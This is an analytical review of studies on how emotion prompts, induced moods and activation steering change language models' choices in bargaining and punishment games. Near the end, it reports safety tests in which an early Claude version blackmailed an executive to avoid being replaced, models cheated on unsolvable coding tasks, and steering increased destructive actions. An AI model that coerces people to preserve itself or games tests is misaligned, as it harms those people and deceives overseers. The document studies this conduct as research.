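Two years before *Deal Me Maybe*, *The Good, the Bad, and the Hulk-like GPT* (Mozikov, Severin et al., 2024) tested emotion prompts on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in four games with fixed moves: the dictator game, the ultimatum game, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. The models faced preset offers and programmed opponents, which avoids the complications of having them play copies of themselves.

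Their design also varied the cause of the emotion, which *Deal Me Maybe* did not. The basic prompt was "Also, now you are angry, which can affect your choices." In a second version, the model had just discovered that the other player had plagiarised its ideas, and in a third, the plagiarist was someone outside the game. Mozikov and colleagues cite studies in which anger over an unrelated event led people to make fairer offers, while anger at a partner reduced cooperation.

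GPT-3.5 showed this contrast in the dictator game, giving more when an outsider had angered it and less when the other player had. But as an ultimatum responder, it rejected every offer when angry, even offers of nearly the whole pot, whatever the cause of its anger. Few people would turn down $9 out of $10 because a colleague had stolen their idea. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering made it accept more of the generous offers, but it still rejected far too many when angry.

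GPT-4 was steadier, splitting the money equally as a dictator in most conditions and always accepting offers of more than half as a responder. Anger still made it less generous, but the effect disappeared in the dictator game when the model reasoned first. Emotion prompts may therefore have their largest effect when a model has to answer in a single word.

The wording of the prompts is a problem because the phrase "which can affect your choices" suggests to the model that its choices should change. In one explanation, GPT-4 wrote that anger might lead to "competitive or spiteful choices" before settling on what it called a rational approach. It was applying general knowledge about anger to its next move. The plagiarism story also gives the model a grievance, not just an emotion. GPT-3.5 explained one move as punishment for the stolen ideas, which even a calm player might consider fair.

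In the Battle of the Sexes, emotion appeared to make GPT-4 play better. Without an emotion prompt, it kept choosing its own favourite activity, as in the experiment by Akata and colleagues. When told it was afraid or angry, it began taking turns with an alternating opponent by the third round. Mozikov and colleagues present this as a benefit of emotion, but they had no human studies of emotion in this game for comparison and did not test whether an unemotional sentence would have had the same effect.

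Later in 2024, *EAI*, by Mozikov, Severin and colleagues, extended the work to eleven models, five languages and a public goods game. Over five runs as the responder in the ultimatum game, GPT-3.5 accepted 32.1% of offers with no emotion, 0.1% when angry, 5.4% when disgusted, 14.9% when sad, 24.2% when afraid and 62.2% when happy. In *Deal Me Maybe*, anger also brought agreement close to zero and happiness roughly doubled it, although that experiment involved a long conversation rather than a single yes-or-no answer.

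The baseline was less stable than this average suggests. In five runs with identical settings and the temperature at zero, GPT-3.5's acceptance rate without emotion was 47% in the first run, the figure given in the paper's main table, and between 26% and 30% in the other four. The drop under anger is far too large for this variation to explain, but the smaller effect of fear would depend heavily on which run was the baseline.

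In English, anger lowered acceptance in all eleven models, as it does in people. In the dictator game, people angered by something outside the game gave more, but nine of the eleven models gave less when the results for different causes of anger were combined. GPT-4o gave more, as people did, when the cause was outside the game. A study that prompts a model with "you are angry" without giving a cause may therefore test a different kind of anger from the one in the human experiment.

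The human standard is uncertain for some emotions. For disgust, *EAI* uses a finding that disgusted people accept more ultimatum offers, though other studies have found that they reject more. For the prisoner's dilemma, the first paper cites an experiment in which happy people cooperated less, while *EAI* treats greater cooperation by happy models as a match with human results. The same model can therefore look more or less human depending on which human study it is compared with.

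In their first paper, Mozikov and colleagues called GPT-3.5 a good candidate for simulating emotional people in strategic settings. After testing more models and games for their second, they concluded that none of the models was consistently human-like. GPT-3.5 was still the closest overall, but it matched people much less closely in Russian than in English. Neither experiment had human participants. The group has since proposed *HL-EAI*, a testbed in which people and models would play each other while the software detects the person's emotions and displays the model's.

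### Agents that choose an emotion in order to win

In the experiments so far, the researcher picked the emotion and the model kept it. Others have built agents that choose a new emotion each turn to try to improve the result.

*EmoMAS* (Long, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses three components to recommend the negotiator's next emotion. One follows a rule from game theory, one learns from past rewards and one uses a language model to judge which emotion would be psychologically plausible. A coordinator gives more weight to whichever has been most reliable. The gains were small. In debt negotiations using GPT-4o mini, success rose from 90% to 100%, but the average outcome rose only from 14.5% to 14.8%, and the confidence intervals almost completely overlapped. In negotiations over surgery schedules, success fell slightly, from 86% to 84%.

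Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoDistill*, trained a small model instead. They first generated 8,000 negotiations in each of four settings, choosing one of 28 emotion labels at random at every turn. From these, one component learned which emotion tended to lead to better results in which situation, and a model with 7 billion parameters learned to express that emotion in words. The utility score measures how favourable the agreement is, and is zero if the negotiation fails.

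In debt negotiations, a large model scored 5.0 with no emotion prompt, 40.6 with random emotions and 72.2 with the full system, so well-chosen emotions can explain only part of the gain. Without an emotion prompt, the model reached a deal in only half the negotiations and got poor terms when it did. Almost any emotional prompt may have helped by disrupting the model's usual polite, accommodating style.

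Most of the improvement came from training the small model on examples of successful negotiation, which raised its score from 8.8 to 55.0 without any emotion labels. Training with labels and a learned choice of emotion brought it to 69.8. In a disaster rescue scenario, however, the full system scored 30.0, below the untrained small model's 37.9. Each of these scores comes from only 20 test scenarios, and results varied widely between them.

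We can't infer much from these agents' success about whether they resemble people. They are rewarded in training for getting good deals, so an agent might express fear in one message and joy in the next if that worked, even if nothing the other side did would explain either emotion. People sometimes use emotion tactically too, as Jang and Bottom's buyers did, but a tactic that works against a language model might seem absurd to a person.

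The results also don't show whether the opponents reacted to the emotion itself. An agent prompted to sound angry may demand more money as well as use harsher words, and the opponent may respond only to the demand. Long and colleagues found that the full system kept its advantage against two large models it had not trained with, scoring 68.9 against each. Against a much smaller opponent, its score fell to 13.3. They did not test it against people, and they warn against treating their results as evidence of how people would perceive the negotiations.

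## Letting emotion arise from an unfair situation

Showing a model an unfair split is a stronger test than telling it "you are angry", because a model told to be angry may simply be following the instruction. If the prompt never mentions anger, and the model reports a bad feeling and then pays to punish the person responsible, it does so without being told which emotion to have or what to do about it. A researcher can also vary the split to see whether the reaction grows with the unfairness.

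However, a calm player with a rule against unfairness would punish too, so punishment alone doesn't show that a player is emotional. To learn whether emotion plays a part, the researcher has to ask about it, which puts emotion back into the prompt.

### The punishment task

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the third-party punishment game. In each round, Player 1 divides 30 points with Player 2, either evenly or in Player 1's favour, from 16–14 to 20–10. The participant is an onlooker with 10 points, who can keep them all or give up a set number, from 0 to 9, to cut Player 1's earnings to zero without changing Player 2's. Punishment is all or nothing, so an onlooker who punishes a 16–14 split takes 16 points from someone who kept one more than a fair share.

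The six splits and ten prices make 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players. Participants rated their emotion after seeing the split and again after choosing. They scored valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling was) and arousal (how intense it was), both from −100 to +100.

The main study had 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults, and a follow-up had another 142. The models were GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Each model played the game 1,017 times, once with the profile of each person in the main study. Liu and colleagues count these as 4,068 agents, but they aren't independent participants because they are the same four models in different roles.

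The prompts contained some emotional content, because each profile included scores for emotional reactivity and sensitivity to injustice. They also came close to specifying which splits the models should punish. According to the instructions, an even split might indicate fairness, while other allocations were "not absolutely fair".

### How often people and models punished

People punished in 35% of rounds, o3-mini in 68%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, DeepSeek-V3 in 82% and GPT-3.5 in 86%. A player who punished every uneven split and no even split would punish in 50 of the 60 rounds (83%), close to the rates for both DeepSeek models.

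The table shows how often each group punished three of the splits at the lowest and highest prices, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| | 15–15, free | 16–14, free | 20–10, free | 15–15, 9 points | 16–14, 9 points | 20–10, 9 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 39% | 84% | 7% | 9% | 32% |
| o3-mini | 1% | 99% | 100% | 1% | 35% | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 98% | 99% | 8% | 85% | 90% |
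| DeepSeek-V3 | 0% | 99% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 42% | 70% | 99% | 57% | 89% | 99% |

People punished more as the split became more unfair. DeepSeek-V3 never punished an even split but almost always punished one that was off by a single point. Liu and colleagues describe the models as following this all-or-nothing rule. It fits the two DeepSeek models well, but o3-mini followed it only when punishing cost little. At the highest cost, o3-mini punished the most unfair split more than twice as often as the mildest unfair one.

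The models also responded less to the price than people did, measured in percentage points. Averaged over the five uneven splits, raising the price from 0 to 9 points lowered punishment by 52 percentage points in people, 34 in o3-mini, 11 in DeepSeek-R1 and 1 in DeepSeek-V3. In GPT-3.5, punishment rose by 9 points. Measured in odds, however, the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded slightly more than people did. Odds give more weight to changes near 100%, where a fall from 99% to 90% is only 9 percentage points but means the model spares the offender ten times as often.

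People's restraint is striking given how little was at stake. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the highest price was just over one US cent. The models' instructions gave amounts in dollars, but the models had no real money to lose.

GPT-3.5 often punished even splits, and did so more when punishing cost more, so its results are hard to interpret as outrage at unfairness. It also refused over 90% of the prompts until the researchers added a message telling it to act as a fictional human participant, so its instructions differed from those of the other models.

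### How closely punishment followed the reported emotion

After unfair splits, people's average valence was only −4, while the models' averages ranged from −22 for DeepSeek-V3 to −52 for DeepSeek-R1. Worse feelings went with more punishment in people and in every model, but the link was much stronger in the models, except in GPT-3.5. With the price held constant, the correlation between valence and punishment was −0.19 in people, −0.10 in GPT-3.5, −0.44 in DeepSeek-V3, −0.62 in DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 in o3-mini. Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation that valence and punishment have in common, which is about 4% in people and 53% in o3-mini.

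The profiles may explain part of the link. An agent whose profile describes it as highly sensitive to injustice may report worse feelings and also punish more, without either causing the other.

People rated their emotion before they saw the price of punishment, whereas the models received the split, the price and all the questions together, and wrote both ratings and the choice on a single line. A reasoning model could therefore make its choice in its chain of thought and then write a "before" rating to match. The ratings suggest that the models took the price into account. DeepSeek-V3 reported worse feelings about the same split when punishment cost more, while the price made almost no difference to people's ratings.

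Liu and colleagues also estimated how much of the effect of unfairness on punishment runs through emotion. They multiplied the effect of a fairer split on valence by the effect of valence on punishment when the split stays the same. At an average price, this is 0.341 × (−0.082) = −0.028, so when Player 2 received about 1.4 points more, the improvement in people's feelings went with a 2.8-percentage-point fall in punishment. The table shows this fall at different prices.

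| | Low price | Average price | High price |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| o3-mini | 3.9 | 7.8 | 11.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

As the cost rose, the emotional pathway weakened in people but strengthened in both reasoning models. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a difference in mechanism, where cost restrains emotion in people but not in the models.

A simpler explanation is that emotion can only make a difference when the choice is in doubt. At low prices, the reasoning models punished nearly every uneven split, so a worse feeling could hardly raise the rate. At high prices they sometimes held back, so the rating could better predict the choice. People's choices, by contrast, varied most when punishment was cheap, and they seldom punished when it was expensive. The opposite trends could therefore appear even if emotion worked the same way in people and models.

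The paper's main claim is that models put emotion ahead of cost. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each choice from the split, the price and the two emotion ratings, then calculated how much each contributed to the predictions. The ratings contributed 35% for people and 65% for o3-mini, while the price contributed 31% and 27%. But predicting choices from ratings doesn't show whether the ratings caused them. The result also depended on the profiles. In a separate run without them, the ratings contributed 41% for o3-mini and the price 44%, so the price contributed more than it did for people.

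Punishing also made participants feel better, though in people the effect was tiny. On a 200-point scale, their valence improved by 0.7 points more after punishing than after accepting, and they ended up at about +17 either way. DeepSeek-R1's valence rose far more when it punished, but mainly because it had started much lower, and it still ended up less positive than when it accepted the split.

### Does the rating cause the punishment?

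In the follow-up, the models played the same 60 rounds without rating their emotions. Liu and colleagues found that asking for ratings increased punishment. They estimate that a person with a 50% chance of punishing without the ratings would have about a 66% chance when asked for them. From the same 50% baseline, the chance would rise to 67% for o3-mini, 85% for DeepSeek-R1, 92% for DeepSeek-V3 and over 99% for GPT-3.5.

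The researchers call this the first causal evidence that language models use emotion in moral decisions. They also argue that it cannot be explained by an association inherited from the training text.

But the training text could easily produce this effect. Once a model has written a valence of −60, it continues from text that includes that number, and punishment is a more natural continuation than forgiveness, because people who have just said how upset they are seldom forgive the offender. The punishment may well result from the number the model wrote rather than from an emotional state that existed before the question. Asking a reasoning model for a rating might have a similar effect even before it writes the number, by leading it to think about feelings before it chooses.

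DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning fits this explanation. After it punished someone, its reasoning in the next round contained more negative language and it was more likely to punish again, even though each round involved new players. People showed no such escalation. A model that tends to stay consistent with its earlier text would behave this way, though one could also describe it as anger that carries over.

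The two versions of the prompt differed in their sample answers as well as in whether they asked for ratings. The sample with ratings showed a valence of −33 after the split, a decision to punish, and a valence of +24 afterwards, which is the same pattern the study reported. Models often copy sample answers, as Gao and colleagues found in the 11–20 game. Both samples showed a decision to punish, so copying that decision can't explain the difference between the versions. But only the sample with ratings showed a bad feeling before the punishment and relief after it.

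Liu and colleagues used a control task to test whether any extra question would have the same effect, but they report it only for people. Instead of rating their emotions, 66 participants solved simple sums and clicked on the answers on a similar grid. Their punishment rate did not change significantly, while that of the 76 people who rated their emotions rose. Without the same control for the models, we can't tell whether they reacted to the question about emotion or to having to write numbers before choosing.

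The evidence from people has limits too. Participants always played five rounds without ratings, then ten with ratings, then five without. Punishment stayed higher in the last five rounds, which may mean that the emotion lingered or that people punish more as the game goes on. The sums group makes the second explanation less likely, but the direct comparison between the groups treats the 142 people's 1,420 decisions as if each came from a different person, which overstates how certain the result is. Participants also saw splits that were much more unfair than those the models saw, with Player 2 getting between 10% and 23% of the money, so the sizes of the effects in people and models are not directly comparable.

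Making an emotion explicit does not always lead people to punish more, either. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 prisoner's dilemma experiment by Philippsen and colleagues in which communicating emotions reduced punishment but expressing them privately did not.

A researcher could test how the rating affects a model's choice by changing it before the model chooses. If changing −60 to +20 stops the model from punishing the same split, the written number is driving the choice. A researcher could also ask the model to rate how fair the split is, without mentioning feelings. If that raises punishment just as much, the effect has little to do with emotion. Collecting the emotion ratings in a separate session would show whether they still predict choices when they aren't in the model's context.

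### The comparison with child development

Liu and colleagues suggest that language models are developing much as children do. They argue that children first react to unfairness in a categorical, emotional way and later learn to weigh the costs. Similarly, GPT-3.5 responded weakly to emotion and wrongly to cost, DeepSeek-V3 responded strongly to emotion but barely to cost, and the two reasoning models responded to both.

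The release dates don't fit this sequence. By the researchers' preferred measure, o3-mini was the closest to people in weighing emotion and cost, yet it came out in January 2025, two months before the version of DeepSeek-V3 they tested. The ranking also depends on the measure of closeness, and DeepSeek-V3 comes first on the simplest one. With only four models from two companies, a difference between developers or training methods could easily look like a stage of development.

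*Outraged AI* included no children, and the evidence from children doesn't clearly match the models' behaviour. *The development and motivations of children's third-party intervention preference in group cooperation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let children respond to someone who had broken a norm of cooperation. Of the 18 four-year-olds, 11 chose to reward and 6 to punish. Of the 15 five-year-olds, 5 chose to reward and 8 to punish. These groups are small, and the onlookers in *Outraged AI* had no option to reward anyone. Still, DeepSeek-V3 punished almost automatically, and the four-year-olds did not. The comparison with children is interesting, but these results give little reason to expect models to go through the same stages.

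### Emotion from an imagined story

Another way to induce a mood without naming it is to give the model an unrelated story before the task, much as psychologists show people film clips.

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotion to descriptions of moral situations. The models judged the behaviour more acceptable when the emotion was positive and less acceptable when it was negative, and up to 20% of their yes-or-no verdicts reversed. However, the models had nothing at stake in judging someone else's behaviour, and the emotion was part of the situation they had to judge.

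Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, kept the emotion separate from the task. They asked a model to imagine an event that would, for example, make it very angry, and to describe it in about 100 words without naming the emotion. One model wrote about a friend who lost a job to someone less deserving. The researchers then started a new conversation in which the user asked how the model was feeling, used the story as the model's answer, and began the game.

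The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player repeatedly draws from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of large penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw but make money in the long run. Players must learn this by trial and error. The score is the number of draws from good decks minus the number from bad ones, so switching one draw from bad to good adds 2 points.

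Ho and colleagues tested four small open-weight models, GPT-oss-20b, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. Each model played as three kinds of agent. One saw a list of past results, another wrote brief reasoning before each choice, and a third kept updating a written strategy. Each combination of model and agent played 18 games with the anger story and 18 matching games without it.

Anger had no reliable effect on average. The researchers compared four measures of performance in each of the 12 combinations, and only 2 of the 48 differences were statistically significant, about as many as expected by chance. Both came from Qwen3 with brief reasoning.

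A small effect is still possible. Anger lowered profits in 10 of the 12 combinations, and the average drop across all 12 was about 6% of the starting money. The average score over 40 rounds fell by about 2 points, the equivalent of one draw moving from a good deck to a bad one. With 18 pairs of games per combination, the individual tests could easily miss a change this small. For the agents that kept a written strategy, the tests could reliably detect only a shift of at least three or four draws in a block of 20.

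After finding no general effect of anger, the researchers looked for effects in particular circumstances. When Qwen2.5 was shown a list of past results, anger made it settle on one deck about 11 rounds earlier. With the same design, GPT-oss-20b settled later when angry. After a poor first 20 rounds, the strategy-writing version of GPT-oss-20b recovered less well when angry. Because this search was exploratory, other experiments would need to confirm these patterns.

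It isn't clear that the story put the models in an angry state. Three people who read 80 of the stories identified the intended emotion 95% of the time, and the models did about as well. This shows that the stories express the intended emotions, but not that a model stays angry for the rest of the game. The prompt for rating the stories was about the emotion in the text, "not your own emotion". The comparison games also had no neutral story, so any effect might come from the 100 extra words in the conversation.

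Ho and colleagues conclude that the models differ from people, whose moods do affect this game. But the human experiment they rely on, by De Vries and colleagues in 2008, compared only happy and sad moods, and found that happy people improved quickly early on while sad people improved more gradually. The detailed tests on models used anger, so that experiment can't show whether the models responded as people would. The task also has no opponent to punish or forgive. The weak results therefore don't contradict the large effects of anger in *Deal Me Maybe*, where the models had an emotion label and another agent to be angry with. A fair comparison of the two methods would need to test the story and the label in the same negotiation.

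## Changing emotion representations inside the model

An emotion label or a story reaches a model as text, so the model may treat it as an instruction or as a hint about what the experimenter expects. Steering changes the model's internal activity instead, so the description of a $2 offer can be identical in the angry and neutral conditions. Any systematic difference in the response then comes from the change inside the model. That difference may not be due to anger, however, because steering in a meaningless direction can also change choices.

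### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer it holds a long list of numbers for every token. This list is the model's internal activity at that point. To steer a model towards anger, a researcher does the following:

1. Collect many texts about anger and many about other emotions.
2. Run them through the model, record the activity at a chosen layer, and average it separately for the two groups.
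3. Subtract one average from the other to get a direction, v.
4. Add a multiple of that direction to the activity, h, while the model reads the game and decides.

v = (average activity on anger texts) − (average activity on texts about other emotions)

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. An α of zero changes nothing, and a negative α pushes the model away from anger. Suppose the activity had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) on anger texts and (1, 1) on the others. The direction is the difference between these averages, (2, 0). If the activity is (0.5, 2) as the model considers an offer, steering with α = 0.5 adds (1, 0) and changes it to (1.5, 2).

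The subtraction removes whatever the two groups of texts share, such as being in English, but it keeps differences other than anger. If the anger texts mention colleagues more often, the direction will partly represent colleagues as well as anger.

Lin and colleagues built their directions from 241 short descriptions of events, written by members of the public, for which at least 80% of readers had agreed on the emotion. They then pushed the middle third of each model's layers along these directions at every token. They also added a step to the recipe above, using a principal component, the line along which a set of points varies most, instead of using the difference between the averages directly. This could be a weakness because they write that they "mean-centered" the data first. If that means subtracting the anger texts' own average, it removes the difference between anger and the other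 emotions, and the line would mainly show how anger texts differ from each other.

To check that steering worked, the researchers asked three Qwen2.5 models to name their current emotion from seven options while steering one layer at a time. At a strength of 1, within the range used in the games, the intended emotion was the most likely answer for 20 of the 88 layers with anger, 3 with happiness, and none with sadness, fear, disgust or surprise. Much stronger steering worked more often, but never at more than 7 layers for fear. In the games they steered many layers at once, so the combined steering was stronger than in this check. Even so, the check gives little assurance that the "fearful" models were in anything like a fearful state.

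Self-reports may also miss a state that is present. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), models rarely named a pain state while researchers steered them towards it, although their reports showed some trace of sadness and fear. An unsteered model that read the steered answers as someone else's writing recognised the emotion more often than the steered models did. Asking a blind reader may therefore be a better check than asking the steered model.

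### Random directions moved choices just as far

Lin and colleagues tested 23 small models, with up to about 4 billion parameters, on the seven games described earlier. The most important part of the experiment is the control, in which they steered the same models in random directions. The table shows results for five of the models when they reasoned before choosing. Magnitude is how far choices moved as a share of the possible range, and alignment is the net movement in the same direction as humans. The first four columns of figures are averages over the games.

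| Model | Magnitude, emotion | Magnitude, random | Alignment, emotion | Alignment, random | Alignment, emotion, ultimatum responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.393 | 0.401 | 0.063 | 0.006 | 0.329 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.376 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.008 | 0.320 |
| Zamba2-2.7B | 0.329 | 0.336 | 0.062 | 0.003 | 0.338 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.239 | 0.245 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.246 | 0.252 | 0.000 | 0.001 | −0.004 |

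With every choice rescaled to an amount between $0 and $10, emotion directions moved Llama's choices by an average of $3.93, and random directions moved them by $4.01. The size of the movement is therefore no evidence that emotion matters. Pushing this model in almost any direction seems to disrupt its decisions.

Emotion did affect which way the choices moved. On the same scale, Llama's net movement in the human direction was 63 cents with emotion directions and 6 cents with random ones. If all the moves were the same size, 58% of them went the human way. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some moves came in pairs of game and emotion where people show little or no effect, so they could not count as aligned. If movement was spread evenly over all the pairs, excluding these would raise the share to roughly 65%. So the emotion directions carry some information about human behaviour,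 but much less than the size of the movement suggests.

With reasoning, random directions moved choices slightly further than emotion directions in all 23 models, by between 0.005 and 0.008. It is odd that this gap is so constant when the shifts themselves range from about 0.13 to 0.39, and it would be worth checking in a replication.

More than half of Llama's alignment came from one role, the ultimatum responder. Lin and colleagues scored nine roles, counting each side of the trust and ultimatum games separately. Llama scored 0.329 as the ultimatum responder and averaged 0.030 over the other eight roles. Several other models also did best as responders.

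A model could easily score well in this role by accident. People are expected to reject more offers under most negative emotions, so a model that rejects more whenever it is disturbed would look human-like even if it didn't respond differently to sadness and disgust. The random directions are a partial check on this, because they averaged only 0.006 over the nine roles. They can't have scored more than about 0.05 for the responder unless negative scores in other roles cancelled it out, so general disturbance is unlikely to explain all of the 0.329. Publishing the random results for each game would show how much it does explain.

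### Models that moved without a pattern

The three Gemma-3 models had average magnitudes of 0.22 to 0.28 and alignment within 0.004 of zero. Their choices changed a lot, but about as often against the human pattern as with it. Increasing the strength of the intervention from 0.6 to 1.5 made almost no difference to how much their choices changed, so the intervention's emotional content is probably not what changed them.

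Lin and colleagues also used the same values of the strength setting α in every model. Because the normal size of the internal activity can differ between models, a push that is large for one may be negligible for another. Scaling each push to the model's usual activity would make the comparison between families fairer.

In the escalation game, some models moved against the human direction. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored −0.014 and InternVL3-1B scored −0.015. Lin and colleagues describe such results as reversals of human expectations, but with magnitudes of 0.42 and 0.37, these models moved almost equally in both directions. Their results are better described as showing no human pattern than as showing the opposite pattern.

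Reasoning seems to have amplified the effects of disturbing the models in general more than it amplified human-like emotion. Emotion directions moved choices further in 18 of the 23 models when the model reasoned first, but random directions also had a larger effect with reasoning in 19. Alignment with people rose in only 9 models and fell in 13. In Qwen3 models, longer reasoning was also associated with more emotional words and larger changes in choice. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias builds up as the model continues to reason.

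Chance variation doesn't explain the effects, even where they aren't human-like. The researchers repeated the experiment on three Qwen2.5 models with some randomness in their answers, and the results still differed significantly from neutral in 256 of 378 combinations of model, game, emotion and strength.

### Emotion directions in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model. The researchers work at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" to "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. They averaged the model's activity over each emotion's stories, starting from the fiftieth token, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main patterns of activity that appear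 in emotionally neutral conversations, to filter out some of what was unrelated to emotion.

The directions respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In prompts where a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the "afraid" direction became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number changed.

The directions are also arranged much as people arrange emotions. Across the 45 emotions that also appeared in a human study, the main axis along which the directions differ correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and another major axis correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of word meanings might show the same structure. The comparison is a check on the method and gives little evidence about how the model behaves.

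Their preference experiment tests behaviour more directly. They asked the model to choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data and helping to defraud elderly people, and turned its choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction more strongly tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" direction more strongly tended to score lower (−0.74).

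The researchers then steered the model while it read the words for half the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would now win about 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the original correlations predicted the effects of steering well (r = 0.85). A general disturbance couldn't easily produce this result, because different directions had different effects and the researchers could predict them. This is stronger evidence than anything in the small-model experiment that the content of the direction matters.

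However, steering the model while it reads an option may just make that option seem more pleasant. A bargaining model steered towards hostility as it reads an offer might reject the offer because it now seems hostile, whatever the model's own "mood". The model was also stating preferences between imagined activities, with no opponent or payoff.

### Blackmail and cheating under pressure

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same study, describes two higher-stakes tests. In one, an early, unreleased version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that it is about to be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. Without steering, it used blackmail 22% of the time. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate, and steering towards "calm" lowered it. The released model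 rarely uses blackmail in this test.

Blackmail is a harsh form of bargaining in which one side threatens harm to win a concession. Moderate steering towards anger increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so lost its leverage. A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects $2 also gives up a possible gain to hurt the other side. This resemblance suggests spite, but strong steering can also damage a model's planning, so the model may just have chosen a poor strategy. Reducing "nervous" activity also increased blackmail, so unpleasant emotions did not all have the same effect.

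In the other test, the researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly but could pass by cheating. Steering towards "calm" reduced cheating, while suppressing "calm" or steering towards "desperate" increased it. When "calm" was suppressed, the model also filled its text with outbursts in capital letters, but under "desperate" steering it sometimes cheated in a composed and methodical tone. A negotiation study that measured only angry or desperate wording would miss a change in behaviour that did not affect the model's tone.

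### Emotions or situations?

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) offers another interpretation, that the "desperate" direction may represent the situation of running out of options and not an emotion, since stories about desperate people usually involve that situation. Steering would then change how the model represents its circumstances, and its behaviour would change as a result.

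Part of the evidence comes from Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model. Steering it towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative emotions reduced them. Steering it towards personality traits such as "perfectionist" also reduced them, which Peiris reasonably takes to suggest that caution was the common factor. Peiris's argument that the text should have looked desperate if desperation caused the cheating is less convincing, because people can act out of desperation and still write calmly. The emotional interpretation is also consistent with some negative emotions restraining a model while others make it reckless, since fear and anger have different effects on people too.

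In bargaining, Peiris's objection resembles the problem Gui and Toubia found with prompts, since an "angry" direction may also encode the assumption that the other side has cheated. Researchers could test this by building a second direction from stories in which people are cheated but stay calm. If it raises rejections as much as the anger direction does, the anger direction's effect probably comes from the implied cheating rather than the anger.

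*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) bases a different criticism on research into human emotion. In people and animals, an emotion reorganises attention, decision speed and motivation. Claude's emotion representations change its output, but there is no evidence of such a reorganisation. The lack of evidence is a good reason not to equate these representations with human emotions, but a model's choices could still follow the human pattern for some other reason.

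### What other researchers could reproduce

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis of how the directions are arranged, using Gemma-2-27B before post-training and 205,200 new stories written by Claude. Valence again matched human ratings well (0.72, compared with 0.81 in the original). Arousal reached 0.67, but only with all 171 emotions and in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) also found a circular arrangement of emotions, using 211,225 labelled texts, and reports that emotional prompts shift a model's activity within the same space. Prompts and steering may therefore work partly through the same representations.

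Hollowell found much of the arrangement in the fixed numbers that Gemma assigns to each token before the first layer processes it. A model can therefore have an orderly map of emotions simply because it has learned how emotion words are related. Hollowell did not test whether the directions change Gemma's behaviour. The small Gemma models in the game experiment are from a later generation, so the two results can't be compared directly. They are still consistent with the idea that a model can represent emotions clearly without those representations affecting its choices.

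When researchers have tested for a specific effect of emotion with closely matched controls, the effect has been small. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed eight emotion directions from two small Qwen models as they judged whether tweets were positive or negative. They compared this with removing random directions, adjusted so that the models' activity changed by the same amount. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points more than removing random ones in one model, and by 1.1 points more in the other. On film reviews, the difference was about 0.6 points in both models and not statistically reliable. Khan and colleagues conclude that they have not established a uniquely emotional mechanism. The study did not involve games, but controls matched this carefully would also improve a game experiment.

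### A lasting mood or a passing response?

Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent emotional state in Claude like the anger a person may carry through a negotiation. The emotion directions track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. They mainly represent the user's anger while the model reads an angry message, then the tone of the coming reply just before it answers. Activity just before the answer predicted the emotion in the reply much better than activity at the end of the user's message did (correlations of 0.87 and 0.59).

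The model can still behave consistently over a long conversation, because it can use its earlier activity each time it writes a token. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026) tested whether steering leaves a trace in that earlier activity that a model can later detect. Berg and Kaiser had models write several short passages about two imaginary zones with meaningless names. They then ran the finished text through the model again, steering its activity in a pleasant or unpleasant direction during the passages about one zone. Finally, they switched the steering off and asked the model to choose which zone to continue in.

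The text was the same in every condition, so only the stored activity could change the model's choice. In five of seven models, pleasant steering made the model more likely to choose that zone and unpleasant steering made it less likely. The other two, Gemma-3-27B and one Qwen3 model, showed no robust effect. Steering in random directions had much smaller effects, centred near zero.

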